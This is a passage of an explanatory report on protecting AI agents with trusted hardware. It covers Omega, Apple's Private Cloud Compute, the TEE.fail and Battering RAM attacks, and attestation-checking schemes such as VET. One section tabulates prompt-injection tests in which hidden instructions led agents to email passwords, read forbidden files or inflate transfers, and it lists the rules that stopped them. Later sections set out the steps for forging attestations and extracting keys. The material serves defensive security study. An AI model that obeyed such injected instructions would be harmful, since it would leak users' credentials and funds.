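Bodea and colleagues illustrate their three requirements with a company that uses two agents to check compliance with financial rules. One reads confidential employee data and writes summaries, while the other searches for supporting documents.

*Isolated computation* means the cloud company can't read or alter anything that handles private data. A confidential virtual machine provides only part of this, because it protects only the main processor's memory. Language models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, and the hypervisor can normally read the GPU's memory.

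*Verifiable dependencies* are necessary because an agent's behaviour depends on parts from several suppliers, such as the model, prompts, tools and any extra weights that adapt the model to a task. The company should be able to check which parts were used to produce a given summary. Omega hashes each part before using it and includes the hash in the agent's attested identity. The design assumes that the part then behaves as expected, and does not defend against a later compromise.

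*Supervised and attributable actions* means that rules govern every tool call and every message to another agent, and a log records what happened. For example, the company could forbid the first agent from sending employee records to unapproved tools. Isolation alone would not stop the agent from doing so, because the hardware protects a misbehaving agent just as well as a good one.

### How Omega divides the machine

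Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels, a feature of AMD's processors that keeps less privileged code out of more privileged code's memory. The agents share a machine because each confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 of them on one server.

A small monitor runs at the highest privilege level. The storage and GPU software runs below it, along with the orchestrator, which starts agents and enforces the rules. The agents and the model run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own memory and can reach the disk or the network only through the software above it.

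Sharing one virtual machine saves memory and time, but it also means that a serious flaw in Omega's middle layer could expose every agent at once. That layer includes Linux and an orchestrator written in Python.

Omega runs the model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The GPU first proves its identity, firmware version and mode. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also rejects access by the host. Anyone who checks the agent needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU, since a genuine virtual machine could be using an unprotected GPU. Omega therefore includes a hash of the GPU's attestation in the processor's signed report.

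*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in a similar way on an Intel processor and an H100. The system can attest a whole chat session and slows common operations by less than 11%. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, such as secretly swapping the GPU.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the investor's trading agent runs on Omega and she asks it whether to sell some of her bitcoin. The agent uses an outside price service and a second agent that specialises in analysis.

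1. Her software sends Omega a random number. Omega returns a signed report that contains this number, the hash of the GPU's attestation and the hash of a new public key. The random number shows that the report is fresh. The key's hash prevents the host from substituting its own key and reading the conversation.
2. She sends her question and her rules in encrypted form. The host carries the message but sees only its size and timing.
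3. The agent looks up her earlier instructions. These are on the host's disk, outside the protected machine, so Omega encrypts each entry and gives it a number from a counter that only goes up. Omega can then detect an altered or outdated entry, but the host can still delete the data.
4. The agent passes the question and her instructions to the model on the GPU. They stay protected throughout.
5. The model asks for the current bitcoin price. The orchestrator checks that the rules allow this and sends the request to the price service. *Here data leaves protection.* Encryption hides the request from the host, but the price service can read it, keep it or return a false price.
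6. The agent hands the price and the portfolio to the analyst. If the analyst runs in the same virtual machine, the data goes through shared memory and stays protected. If it runs elsewhere, *the data leaves Omega's protection* and its safety depends on the other machine.
7. Omega returns the answer with a log and a second signed report, which covers the question, the rules, the answer, and the model and code that produced it.

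The agent connects to the price service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for giving agents access to tools. Omega can check that it has reached the right service, but that service may still supply wrong data.

Forough and colleagues point out that even when traffic is encrypted, the host may also see which tool an agent contacts, when the agent delegates work and how many rounds a task takes. If the trading agent always contacts a certain exchange just before it sells, the host may be able to guess that a sale is coming.

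### Speed and the number of agents

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. The agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and performed tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks such as tracking an order or replying to a comment.

Each turn in Omega took on average 7% longer than with an ordinary virtual machine for each agent, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way to separate programs that gives no protection from the host. A turn that takes ten seconds in a container would take 13.6 seconds in Omega, which is probably fast enough for most trading strategies.

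Some of the other results, partly calculated from the ratios Bodea and colleagues give, are:

| | Containers | One confidential virtual machine per agent | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | about 0.03 s | 18.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Time until the model's first output | 20 ms | 32 ms | 31 ms |
| Wait for a start exceeded by 1% of requests (simulation) | about 1.7 s | 38.4 s | about 2 s |

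Omega was 5 to 20% faster per turn than separate confidential virtual machines, partly because its agents start faster, so an agent that runs for months would benefit much less. The comparison leaves out the time Omega needs to hash its components.

Omega's checks add almost 26 seconds to a first request if it has nothing stored from earlier. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, and the question and answer together took another 0.2. Later requests can reuse most of the results and need only the 0.2 seconds for the question and answer.

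It is less clear how many working agents fit on one machine. Omega used less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential virtual machines, but the agents in this test were idle. To study a busier system, Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. They assumed that each server could keep up to 500 agents ready. The simulation suggests that Omega could schedule agents almost as quickly as containers, but a real server with hundreds of active agents might hit other limits, especially if the agents share one GPU.

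More seriously, the tested prototype lacked the privilege levels and the secure start-up procedure. Bodea and colleagues measured how long one switch between levels takes and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This makes a large slowdown unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the levels would keep a hostile agent away from the others.

### What the attack tests covered

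None of the attack tests involved a malicious host. Bodea and colleagues tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They adapted a benchmark called MCPSecBench and ran GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, with simulated tools. Each of the five kinds of attack had 20 prompts, which they ran ten times:

| Hidden instruction | Success without rules | Rule that stopped it |
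|---|---|---|
| Email the user's passwords to a stranger | 99.5% | Send email only to approved addresses |
| Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | Make at most one purchase |
| Read a forbidden file | 100% | Read only listed files |
| Show the user's login data | 99.5% | Use no tool without explicit permission |
| Add 1,000 dollars to a transfer | 100% | Ask the user before any transfer |

With the rules in place, no attack succeeded. But Bodea and colleagues wrote the rules for these particular attacks, and the result for transfers assumes that the user notices the wrong amount and refuses. The rules also can't prevent harm from actions they permit, such as buying an overpriced token on an approved exchange.

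Blocking an attack did not always let the agent complete the user's task. Without an attack, GPT OSS 120B called the right tool for 99% of prompts. Hidden instructions lowered this to 71% when there were no rules, and adding the rules raised it to 81%. A smaller DeepSeek model fell from 76% to 18%, and the rules raised it only to 27%. So an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop the agent from doing its job.

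Bodea and colleagues rely on the hardware's design for protection from the host. They analysed the exchange of signed reports with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, and proved that an attacker who controls the network can't make a user accept a result that did not come from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works correctly.

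### Why evidence from single model calls is not enough

Omega is one of seven systems that Forough and colleagues examined closely in their survey of May 2026. They consider it one of the more complete designs, but conclude that no broadly established framework yet protects a production agent from end to end. The hardware itself is already in use. They cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it.

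Forough and colleagues rate Omega's protection as direct for five of their nine security goals, including the privacy of inputs and the integrity of tool calls. They rate it as partial for the other four: the privacy of memory, the origin of information, the freshness of evidence and resistance to side channels (indirect leaks, such as through timing). The side-channel rating seems generous, because Bodea and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. Forough and colleagues also describe Omega's tests as showing how easily an attacker can impersonate a tool server, but Bodea and colleagues did not test impersonation because they expected Omega's design to prevent it.

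Most of the evidence for confidential computing in AI comes from single model calls, in which a text goes in and an answer comes out. Forough and colleagues cite encouraging tests in which confidential GPUs processed only 4 to 8% less text in a given time. Three of the seven systems they examined protect only such calls. The researchers argue that results from single calls transfer only partly to agents, for reasons that differ by area.

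*Memory* has to stay private long after a model call ends. A system that protects a conversation during the call may be unable to protect a year of conversations stored on disk, or to detect that the host has restored an older copy. Forough and colleagues found no deployed framework that protects vector stores, the databases agents use to search old texts by meaning. Omega encrypts an agent's saved state, but it is harder to search millions of documents without revealing which ones the agent reads.

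*Tools* send data and commands out of the protected machine. Tests of model calls can show that nobody altered the model's answer, but they can't show whether the agent is allowed to send the resulting command or what the recipient will do with it.

*Cooperation* adds other machines and other owners. A slowdown of 4 to 8% on one GPU does not show whether two agents can establish each other's identity or detect when the host resends an old message.

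Design shortcuts can also undermine protection for the model itself. To save time, some systems keep only part of a model in protected hardware and disguise the data they send to an ordinary GPU. Forough and colleagues describe an attack on systems that reuse the values used to disguise the data. The attack recovered the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

### Chains of agents and tools

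Remote attestation normally involves two parties, one that provides evidence and one that checks it. Suppose the investor checks her trading agent, the trading agent checks an analyst on another company's server, and the analyst checks a price service. The investor then has evidence only about her own agent. To trust the price, she would have to know which version of the price service the analyst accepted, how recent that service's evidence was, and whether anyone has since withdrawn that version. She would also have to know whether the analyst was allowed to involve another service.

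Forough and colleagues say nobody has proposed a complete method for combining all this evidence. Omega avoids part of the problem by keeping cooperating agents in one virtual machine, where a single orchestrator can check them. This doesn't work if the agents belong to companies that insist on using their own servers.

Two of the other systems address parts of the problem. *AttestMCP* adds proof of identity and permissions to MCP, which has no such checks. In the 847 attack scenarios analysed for it, prompt injection succeeded 23 to 41% more often through MCP than through comparable connections. *BlockA2A* records agents' actions on a blockchain, where it can also withdraw their permissions.

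Even a complete chain of attestations would not show that the agents had understood the task. If the investor asks for "less risk", her agent may tell the analyst to reduce the bitcoin holding, and the analyst may recommend selling all of it, even if every program in the chain is genuine and unaltered. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the last action stayed within what the user originally authorised.

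### Apple's service that forgets

Apple has offered protected model calls to the public since 2024 through Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that Apple promised to process users' data only while answering a request, not to store it, and to keep it inaccessible even to Apple.

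*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original description of the design, rules out any privileged interface that would let Apple's own server maintenance staff bypass the protections. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple explains that the servers have no remote command line or interactive debugging tools. The staff still need error logs and performance figures, but have to collect them without exposing users' data.

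These measures restrict individual employees more than they restrict Apple. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that the company has approved, so in principle it could approve a harmful version. Apple tries to make this detectable by publishing the software for inspection. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also points to source code and offers rewards for security flaws, including those that require physical or internal access. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls the design far better than many others, but the security firm was commenting on Apple's announcement and did not audit the servers.

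PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also use Google's cloud, so another company is now one of the hosts. The new servers combine confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with confidential GPUs from NVIDIA. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes several extra precautions:

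- Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable record of all the Google hardware in PCC. It can add entries but not remove them, which makes it harder for anyone to slip in a manipulated server.
- Software that could leak users' data needs attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so one manufacturer's stolen signing key would not be enough to fake it.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from outside input.
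- The software that runs the model restarts after a short time, which limits how long an intruder can remain in it.

Some protections were not ready at the announcement. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple planned to add them during the test period.

PCC's task is easier than Omega's because PCC doesn't have to keep users' data after it answers a request. An intruder who gets into a PCC server for one minute may see the requests it handles in that minute, but one who gets into an agent with a year of memory may see the whole year. A court can't obtain old conversations from PCC, and a host can't restore an old memory, because neither is stored. Apple can also replace the software without passing users' stored data to the new version, whereas an agent's operator has to transfer the memory at every update.

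Trail of Bits noted in 2024 that Apple can keep its promise that PCC retains nothing only if PCC runs models without training them on users' data. Apple's newer products also have to store memory somewhere. According to Business Standard, the rebuilt Siri can search a user's messages and photos, act in other apps and continue a conversation on another device. MacRumors reports that Apple now sends complex reasoning and tool use to the cloud. If PCC keeps nothing between requests, the conversation history has to be stored on the user's devices or in another service, and its privacy depends on how well they protect it.

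## TEE.fail and Battering RAM, attacks by whoever holds the machine

To trust tee_hee_he, Omega or Apple's servers, an outsider has to rely on a statement signed by a processor. The statement is worthless if somebody else can produce the same signature, and the protection fails if the host can read the memory. In autumn 2025, researchers announced Battering RAM and TEE.fail, two cheap attacks on this kind of hardware. Both require physical access to the server, which its owner has. In May 2026, another group used only software to forge statements from some AMD processors.

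### Why encrypted memory leaks

A TEE encrypts data sent from the processor to the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns. Both 2025 attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. TEE.fail uses it only to record the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM uses it to redirect some of that traffic.

Recording encrypted data should be harmless. But as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the trading agent writes its latest decision to the same address every five minutes (the ciphertexts here are invented):

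| Time | Decision | Ciphertext with deterministic encryption | Ciphertext if every write uses a new random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | hold | 9F3A | 9F3A |
| 10:05 | hold | 9F3A | 41C7 |
| 10:10 | sell | 22B0 | D05E |
| 10:15 | hold | 9F3A | 7B18 |

The host can't decrypt any of this, and it would learn nothing from the last column. But with deterministic encryption, it can tell that the agent changed its mind at 10:10 and changed it back five minutes later. If a sale then appears on the public blockchain, the host knows that 22B0 at this address means "sell". The next time it sees 22B0 there, it can sell before the agent's order has left the machine.

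Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption at every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. The older design would have been of little use for language models, because even the small model in Omega's speed tests, with 8 billion parameters, takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

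### How TEE.fail obtains keys

Chuang and colleagues used the leak to steal signing keys. Many systems, including Intel's attestation, sign with a method called ECDSA, in which the signer picks a new secret number *k* for every signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d* (mod *n*),

where *h* is the hash of the message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve this equation for *d*.

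The signing software processes *k* a few digits at a time, fetching a prepared value for each group of digits from a small table in memory. Chuang and colleagues worked out which ciphertext belonged to which table entry, observed which entries the software used, and so reconstructed *k*. They also needed control of the operating system, which a host also has.

The results differed between manufacturers:

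| Protection | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX (for single programs) and TDX (for whole virtual machines) | Obtained the key with which a processor certifies its attestations, from a fully updated machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP (for whole virtual machines), on recent Zen 5 processors | Obtained signing keys that a standard encryption library was using inside a confidential virtual machine |
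| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Obtained no key, but with a forged Intel attestation, a GPU's attestation from another computer passed as the attacker's own |

AMD's newer processors have a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor. Turning it on closes the leak to software attacks, but an interposer can still read the ciphertexts on their way to the memory module. Asad and colleagues' description of the leak as closed is therefore true only of software attacks. The AMD result doesn't yield a forged attestation, but it matters for the trading agent because Ethereum accounts also sign with ECDSA. An agent's payment key could leak in a similar way, although the attack would have to be adapted to the agent's software.

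Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than 1,000, using second-hand parts and simple tools. That is less than 2% of the 50,000 dollars in the running example. The attacker also needs considerable skill. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual.

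None of the demonstrations involved stealing from an agent, but several were on systems that host agents or do similar work. Chuang and colleagues broke Intel's guarantees for every application that relies on Dstack, the framework tee_hee_he had used a year earlier. They tested two such applications, one that runs programming notebooks and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

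The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. Flashbots, which helps develop BuilderNet, replied that the attacks had not compromised any production system. This is consistent with the researchers' claim, because they attacked a test installation.

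A last demonstration shows that better protection for attestation keys would not be enough. All participating machines in Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, share one master key inside their TEEs. Without attacking the attestation key, Chuang and colleagues read one machine's private key from its memory and used it to get the master key for the whole network.

### Two addresses for the same memory

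Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A processor normally stops the host from using memory addresses that belong to a protected program. Suppose address 100 belongs to the agent and address 900 to the host. The interposer alters the electrical signals on their way to the memory module, so that a request for address 900 reaches the cells that hold the contents of address 100. The request passes the processor's check because the host is allowed to use address 900.

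The host can now copy the agent's encrypted data and replace it. Intel's *More Information Encrypted Memory Frameworks* reports that the researchers could read and write SGX's protected memory at will, and confirms that attestation keys are among the data at risk. Server processors also don't check whether memory contents are current, so a host could in principle roll back the agent's record of what it has spent today while the agent is still running. This would be harder to notice than restarting the agent from an old copy.

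The same group had published a simpler attack, BadRAM, in 2024. It made a memory module report a false size and needed equipment worth 10 dollars, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM's interposer passes that check because it behaves normally during startup and redirects requests only afterwards.

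The interposer costs less than 50 euros and works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven warns that a maintenance worker or a government agency could use one without leaving a trace. Intel says that an optional integrity mode on its newer processors gives some protection against duplicate addresses, but Intel does not claim that this mode stops an attacker who only records traffic, as in TEE.fail.

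### What a host can do with a stolen attestation key

A host with a stolen attestation key can run any code it likes while pretending to run protected code. Suppose the investor's agent gets its payment key from a key service like Dstack's, which gives keys only to machines running an approved version of the code. The firm that operates the agent wants the payment key for itself.

1. The firm buys a server with a genuine, fully updated Intel processor and extracts its certification key.
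2. On an ordinary computer, it starts an altered version of the agent, which sends the payment key to the firm.
3. The key service asks for an attestation that contains a new random number. The firm writes one with this number, the hash of the approved version and a public key of its own. It signs the attestation with a key that the stolen key certifies.
4. The service finds a valid Intel certificate, the latest firmware and an approved version. It encrypts the payment key for the firm's public key and sends it.

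Neither the random number nor the published hashes help, because the firm can copy both into the forgery. The better the developers document the hashes, the easier they are to copy. Omega ties a GPU's attestation to the processor's signed report, but somebody who can write that report can also insert genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a test in which a forged attestation with nonsensical hashes passed at Intel's highest trust level. An outsider who compared the hashes would have rejected that forgery, but the forger could have used the correct hashes.

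The stolen key can also come from a machine other than the one meant to run the agent. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a stranger can buy one, extract its key and request the agent's secrets. An honest host with well-guarded servers can't prevent this. Intel can withdraw a stolen key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft, and Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment, calls such forged attestations indistinguishable from valid ones.

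### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

AMD keeps its attestation keys in a separate security processor on the chip, where an interposer on the memory can't observe them. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the keys another way on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

To stop a host from running old, insecure firmware and claiming to have the latest, AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key. Every chip contains a secret root seed *S*, and the seed for version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, is in simplified form

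*S*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*),

which means that the chip applies the hash function H to the root seed 255 − *v* times. Version 3 receives a seed that has gone through 252 hashes and version 4 one that has gone through 251. Version 4 can compute version 3's seed by hashing its own once more, but nobody can reverse a hash, so version 3 can't compute version 4's. An intruder who takes over version 3 can't sign as version 4.

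All this depends on the root seed. Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the root seed's storage against reading but not against writing, which let them recover the seed. With it, they could forge attestations for any firmware version. A fully updated Milan machine can therefore no longer prove that it is up to date, because a hijacked one can present the same evidence.

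Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan and don't claim that it works on later generations. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, so a customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine can't do it. Each extraction yields the seed of only one chip. An outsider can avoid the problem by refusing attestations from Milan processors.

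AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the flaw from 2021. This is a weak answer, since AMD introduced the versioned keys to keep new firmware trustworthy even if an attacker had taken over an old version. The faulty start-up code is also a permanent part of the chip, so an update can't remove it. The attacker in Shen and Qin's study has only the powers a malicious host has under AMD's own threat model, which include control of the firmware storage but not physical tampering.

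### The manufacturers' threat model

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about SEV-SNP and rules out any mitigation. Intel has told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so these machines will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

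The manufacturers had set this limit before the attacks, and Intel cites its own 2021 paper describing it. Asad and colleagues also think the attacks confirm that physical tampering belongs outside the threat model. But they point out an odd result. In most clouds the same company owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, so the customer is supposed to trust it as the hardware's owner and distrust it as the hypervisor's operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what this technology should protect against.

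Whether the exclusion matters depends on who the host is:

| Host | Can it tamper with the machine? | Effect of excluding physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator that rents from a large cloud company | No | Small, if outsiders can verify where the machine is |
| Operator with its own server | Yes, at leisure | Excludes the attacker that the TEE was meant to stop |
| Cloud company | Yes | Customers depend on the company's honesty and on its control of its staff |
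| Intruder who breaks in over the internet | Rarely | Small, though the Milan attack may still be possible |
| Host under a government order | Possibly | Depends on what the law can require |

For an agent, the second row is the most worrying. Blockchain projects in particular often let anyone join with their own server, as long as it presents a valid attestation. Their developers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, but the TEE manufacturers assume the operator is trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues point out that many such projects dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. Phala (2025), which had also played down physical attacks on tee_hee_he, conceded after TEE.fail that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program runs. It still assured customers of its own cloud service that they were safe.

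The last row is uncertain. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* (2025), it is unclear whether a government could force a cloud company to attack its own TEEs. The engineer at Ritual is more pessimistic and points to national security letters, secret US demands for records, of which the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their processors' root keys and might have to surrender them. However, a demand for existing records is very different from an order to install an interposer, and the engineer presents no evidence that either manufacturer has such copies.

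### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

An outsider worried about physical attacks will want to know who has access to the machine, but can't learn this from attestation. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told the reporter in an article that Wombatech carries.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose adding the missing evidence with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a machine has loaded and signs the record. Cloud companies can certify the TPMs in their own data centres. The outsider then receives two statements, one from the processor with Intel's certificate and one from the TPM with the cloud company's. The design links the statements cryptographically and compares the software they list, which is meant to stop a cheat from combining a statement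 from a processor in his basement with one from a TPM in a Google data centre.

Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel processors in Google's cloud and proved in a mathematical model that it resists a host with malicious software. It doesn't yet work with AMD's processors, which don't record enough about the software that a virtual machine loads after starting. According to Sakurai, obtaining the TPM's statement takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. That is slow for a web page but hardly matters for an agent that identifies itself once an hour.

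The method requires the outsider to trust the cloud company not to tamper with its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that the company would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain from an attack. This argument is convincing for an agent that holds 50,000 dollars on a server owned by Google, but less so for one that holds 50 million dollars on a small hosting company's server. It also does not cover a technician who can steal the money while the employer bears the damage, or a company that acts under a secret order and so risks little of its reputation.

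In a 2026 comparison of the large cloud companies, the engineer at Ritual found that Google signed its firmware but didn't certify that a given confidential virtual machine was in one of its data centres. Anyone could run the published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked just like one from Google, though Google was reportedly working on the problem. Microsoft did certify that a machine was in its cloud, but the hardware attested a layer of Microsoft's software, and outsiders couldn't match that layer's published source code to the running version. Amazon's Nitro system was the easiest to check, but according to the engineer it has no memory encryption and relies entirely on trust in Amazon.

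### TEE Anchor

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. Each processor has a unique identification number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate for this number. An outsider checks the attestation in the usual way, then compares the processor's number with the one in the organisation's certificate.

This stops a stranger from using a key extracted from their own processor, because the organisation has never signed a certificate for that processor's number. A stolen key works only if it comes from one of the organisation's own machines. When the organisation sells a server, it can withdraw that server's certificate itself, without waiting for the manufacturer, so the buyer can't use an extracted key to pose as the seller.

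The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The prototype handles processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. Intel offers a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for its own processors. AMD has one intended only for cloud companies.

TEE Anchor does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and Sakurai acknowledges that the certificate is only as good as the organisation's physical security. Any organisation can issue these certificates, including the firm that operates the trading agent. If the firm certifies a server in its own office, the certificate is genuine but doesn't protect the investor from the firm. She has to decide which organisations' certificates to accept, and a certificate helps her only if she trusts the organisation that issued it more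 than she trusts her operator.

With the Milan attack, an administrator at a trusted data centre could use software to remotely extract the root seed from a Milan processor there. The administrator could then forge attestations that carry a number the organisation has certified, and use them from anywhere. A forger can claim any firmware version on Milan, so attestation may not reveal outdated firmware, although Sakurai expects it to. The organisation would have to stop certifying Milan processors altogether.

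The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, tries to depend less on any single institution. It keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Members can add entries but not delete them. According to Sakurai, a new entry needs a majority vote and evidence that takes effort to produce, such as members inspecting the machine in person. This stops one dishonest member from registering a server in a basement, but it doesn't rule out someone opening the machine a month after the inspection.

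All these answers reduce the number of people who can run a trusted machine. Someone with a server at home can't join unless an institution vouches for them, which defeats the purpose of a network meant to be open to everyone. Flashbots now plans to admit any machine that is provably in an approved data centre, so someone must decide which data centres to approve.

If five institutions independently run the same agent and compare results, a single honest host can expose a false answer, but more hosts also have a chance to steal the agent's secrets. If each has a 2% chance of stealing what its TEE contains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Threshold signing avoids this added risk for the payment key but not for the agent's memory, because every copy of the language model has to read the same conversations and instructions in full.

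## VeriTrade and proof of an agent's outputs without trust in the host

An attestation's reliability depends on the security of the hardware behind it, and the machine's owner may be able to extract its key. Grigor and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on the host's machine. In December 2025 they presented VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework that assumes the host may be completely dishonest and requires it to supply proof for each of the agent's outputs. They tried it with VeriTrade, a trading agent that reads cryptocurrency prices from the data service CoinGecko and betting odds from the prediction market Polymarket, gets a decision from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, and trades on the exchange CoW Swap.

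The VeriTrade paper also compares seven platforms that advertise "autonomous" agents. On four, the operator has full control of the agent. The other three, including ElizaOS, offer only partial independence from the host.

### Core, tools and trace

VET assumes that the host can replace the model, change the agent's inputs, and invent or hide outputs, but can't break standard cryptography or collude with the outside services the agent uses. It also assumes that these services work as described, because they carry out most of a typical agent's operations and the host runs only the code that connects them.

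Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a *core*, which is the language model, plus a set of *tools*. At each step the core reads the transcript so far and returns a text *y* and a list of tool calls. The host's program adds the tools' results to the transcript and calls the core again. The *execution trace* is the record of all the steps,

τ = ((*y*₀, *T*₀), (*y*₁, *T*₁), …, (*y*ₙ, *T*ₙ)),

where *T*ⱼ lists the tools called in step *j*, with the input and result of each. In a simple trade, the core first asks for the bitcoin price, so *T*₀ contains the price service, the word "bitcoin" and the answer, say 60,000 dollars. In the next step *y*₁ is "sell 0.1 bitcoin" and *T*₁ is empty.

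An output is authentic if it occurs in a valid trace of the declared agent. The investor's software checks a separate proof for every call to the core or a tool, then checks that the calls are consistent with each other. If the price service returned 60,000 dollars and the next prompt to the model gives the price as 50,000, the trace is invalid. The investor doesn't have to trust the glue code, because it only converts text into web requests and back by fixed rules, and her software can repeat the conversion.

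She needs to know in advance which agent to expect. VET describes the agent in an *Agent Identity Document*, which lists the model, the tools and what is needed to check their proofs. VeriTrade's document names the exact version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the address of Anthropic's server and the public keys for the proofs. The document's hash is the agent's ID, so an agent with a different model has a different ID.

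### Why the weakest proof decides

The composition theorem in VET states that the proof for the whole agent is sound if the proofs for all its components are. It holds only against adversaries that every one of these proofs withstands:

Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

Here Adv is the set of adversaries a proof is secure against, and ∩ means that an adversary must belong to all the sets. For the model, VeriTrade uses a Web Proof, which is secure against a host that can't corrupt a third party called the notary. For market data, it uses a proxy in an Intel TEE, which is secure against a host that can't break the TEE. The complete proof therefore protects the investor only from a host that can do neither.

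A host that extracts the proxy's key with an attack like TEE.fail can forge a bitcoin price of 50,000 dollars and send it to Claude. Claude's decision to sell will be genuine and come with a valid Web Proof. Adding a tool with its own kind of proof may shrink the set of adversaries who can do no harm, and cannot enlarge it.

### How a Web Proof works

The host can't simply save its encrypted session with Anthropic's server and show it to the investor. In TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web connections, both ends have the same session keys. The host could therefore write an answer itself and encrypt it exactly as the server would have done. A Web Proof prevents this by splitting the keys between the host and the notary during the session:

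1. The host connects to Anthropic's server and sets up the encryption jointly with the notary. They use multi-party computation, a technique with which several parties can calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. Neither of them has the complete keys.
2. The host writes its request, with the prompt and its password for the model service. The host and the notary encrypt the request together, but the notary can't read it.
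3. The server answers as it would answer any customer. Only the host learns the text of the answer.
4. The host commits to the contents of the session, which means that it can't change them later without detection. The notary signs this commitment.
5. The host shows the investor the record with the password blacked out. Her software checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate, and whether the request fits the identity document.

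VeriTrade does this with TLSNotary, an open-source program. According to TLSNotary's documentation, a notary sees when the session takes place, the number and length of the messages, and the encryption method, but doesn't learn which server the host is talking to.

Grigor and colleagues write that the host can hide secrets such as passwords and prompts without weakening the proof. This is true of passwords, but if the prompt is hidden, the investor can't see whether it contained the words "recommend this token". The host would also have to prove that the hidden prompt matches a hash the investor accepted beforehand.

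### Who should be the notary

A host and a notary that collude can forge proofs of sessions that never happened, as TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) acknowledges. If the investor acts as the notary herself, she doesn't have to trust anyone else in that role, but her computer must be online for every decision, and the proof won't convince anyone who distrusts her.

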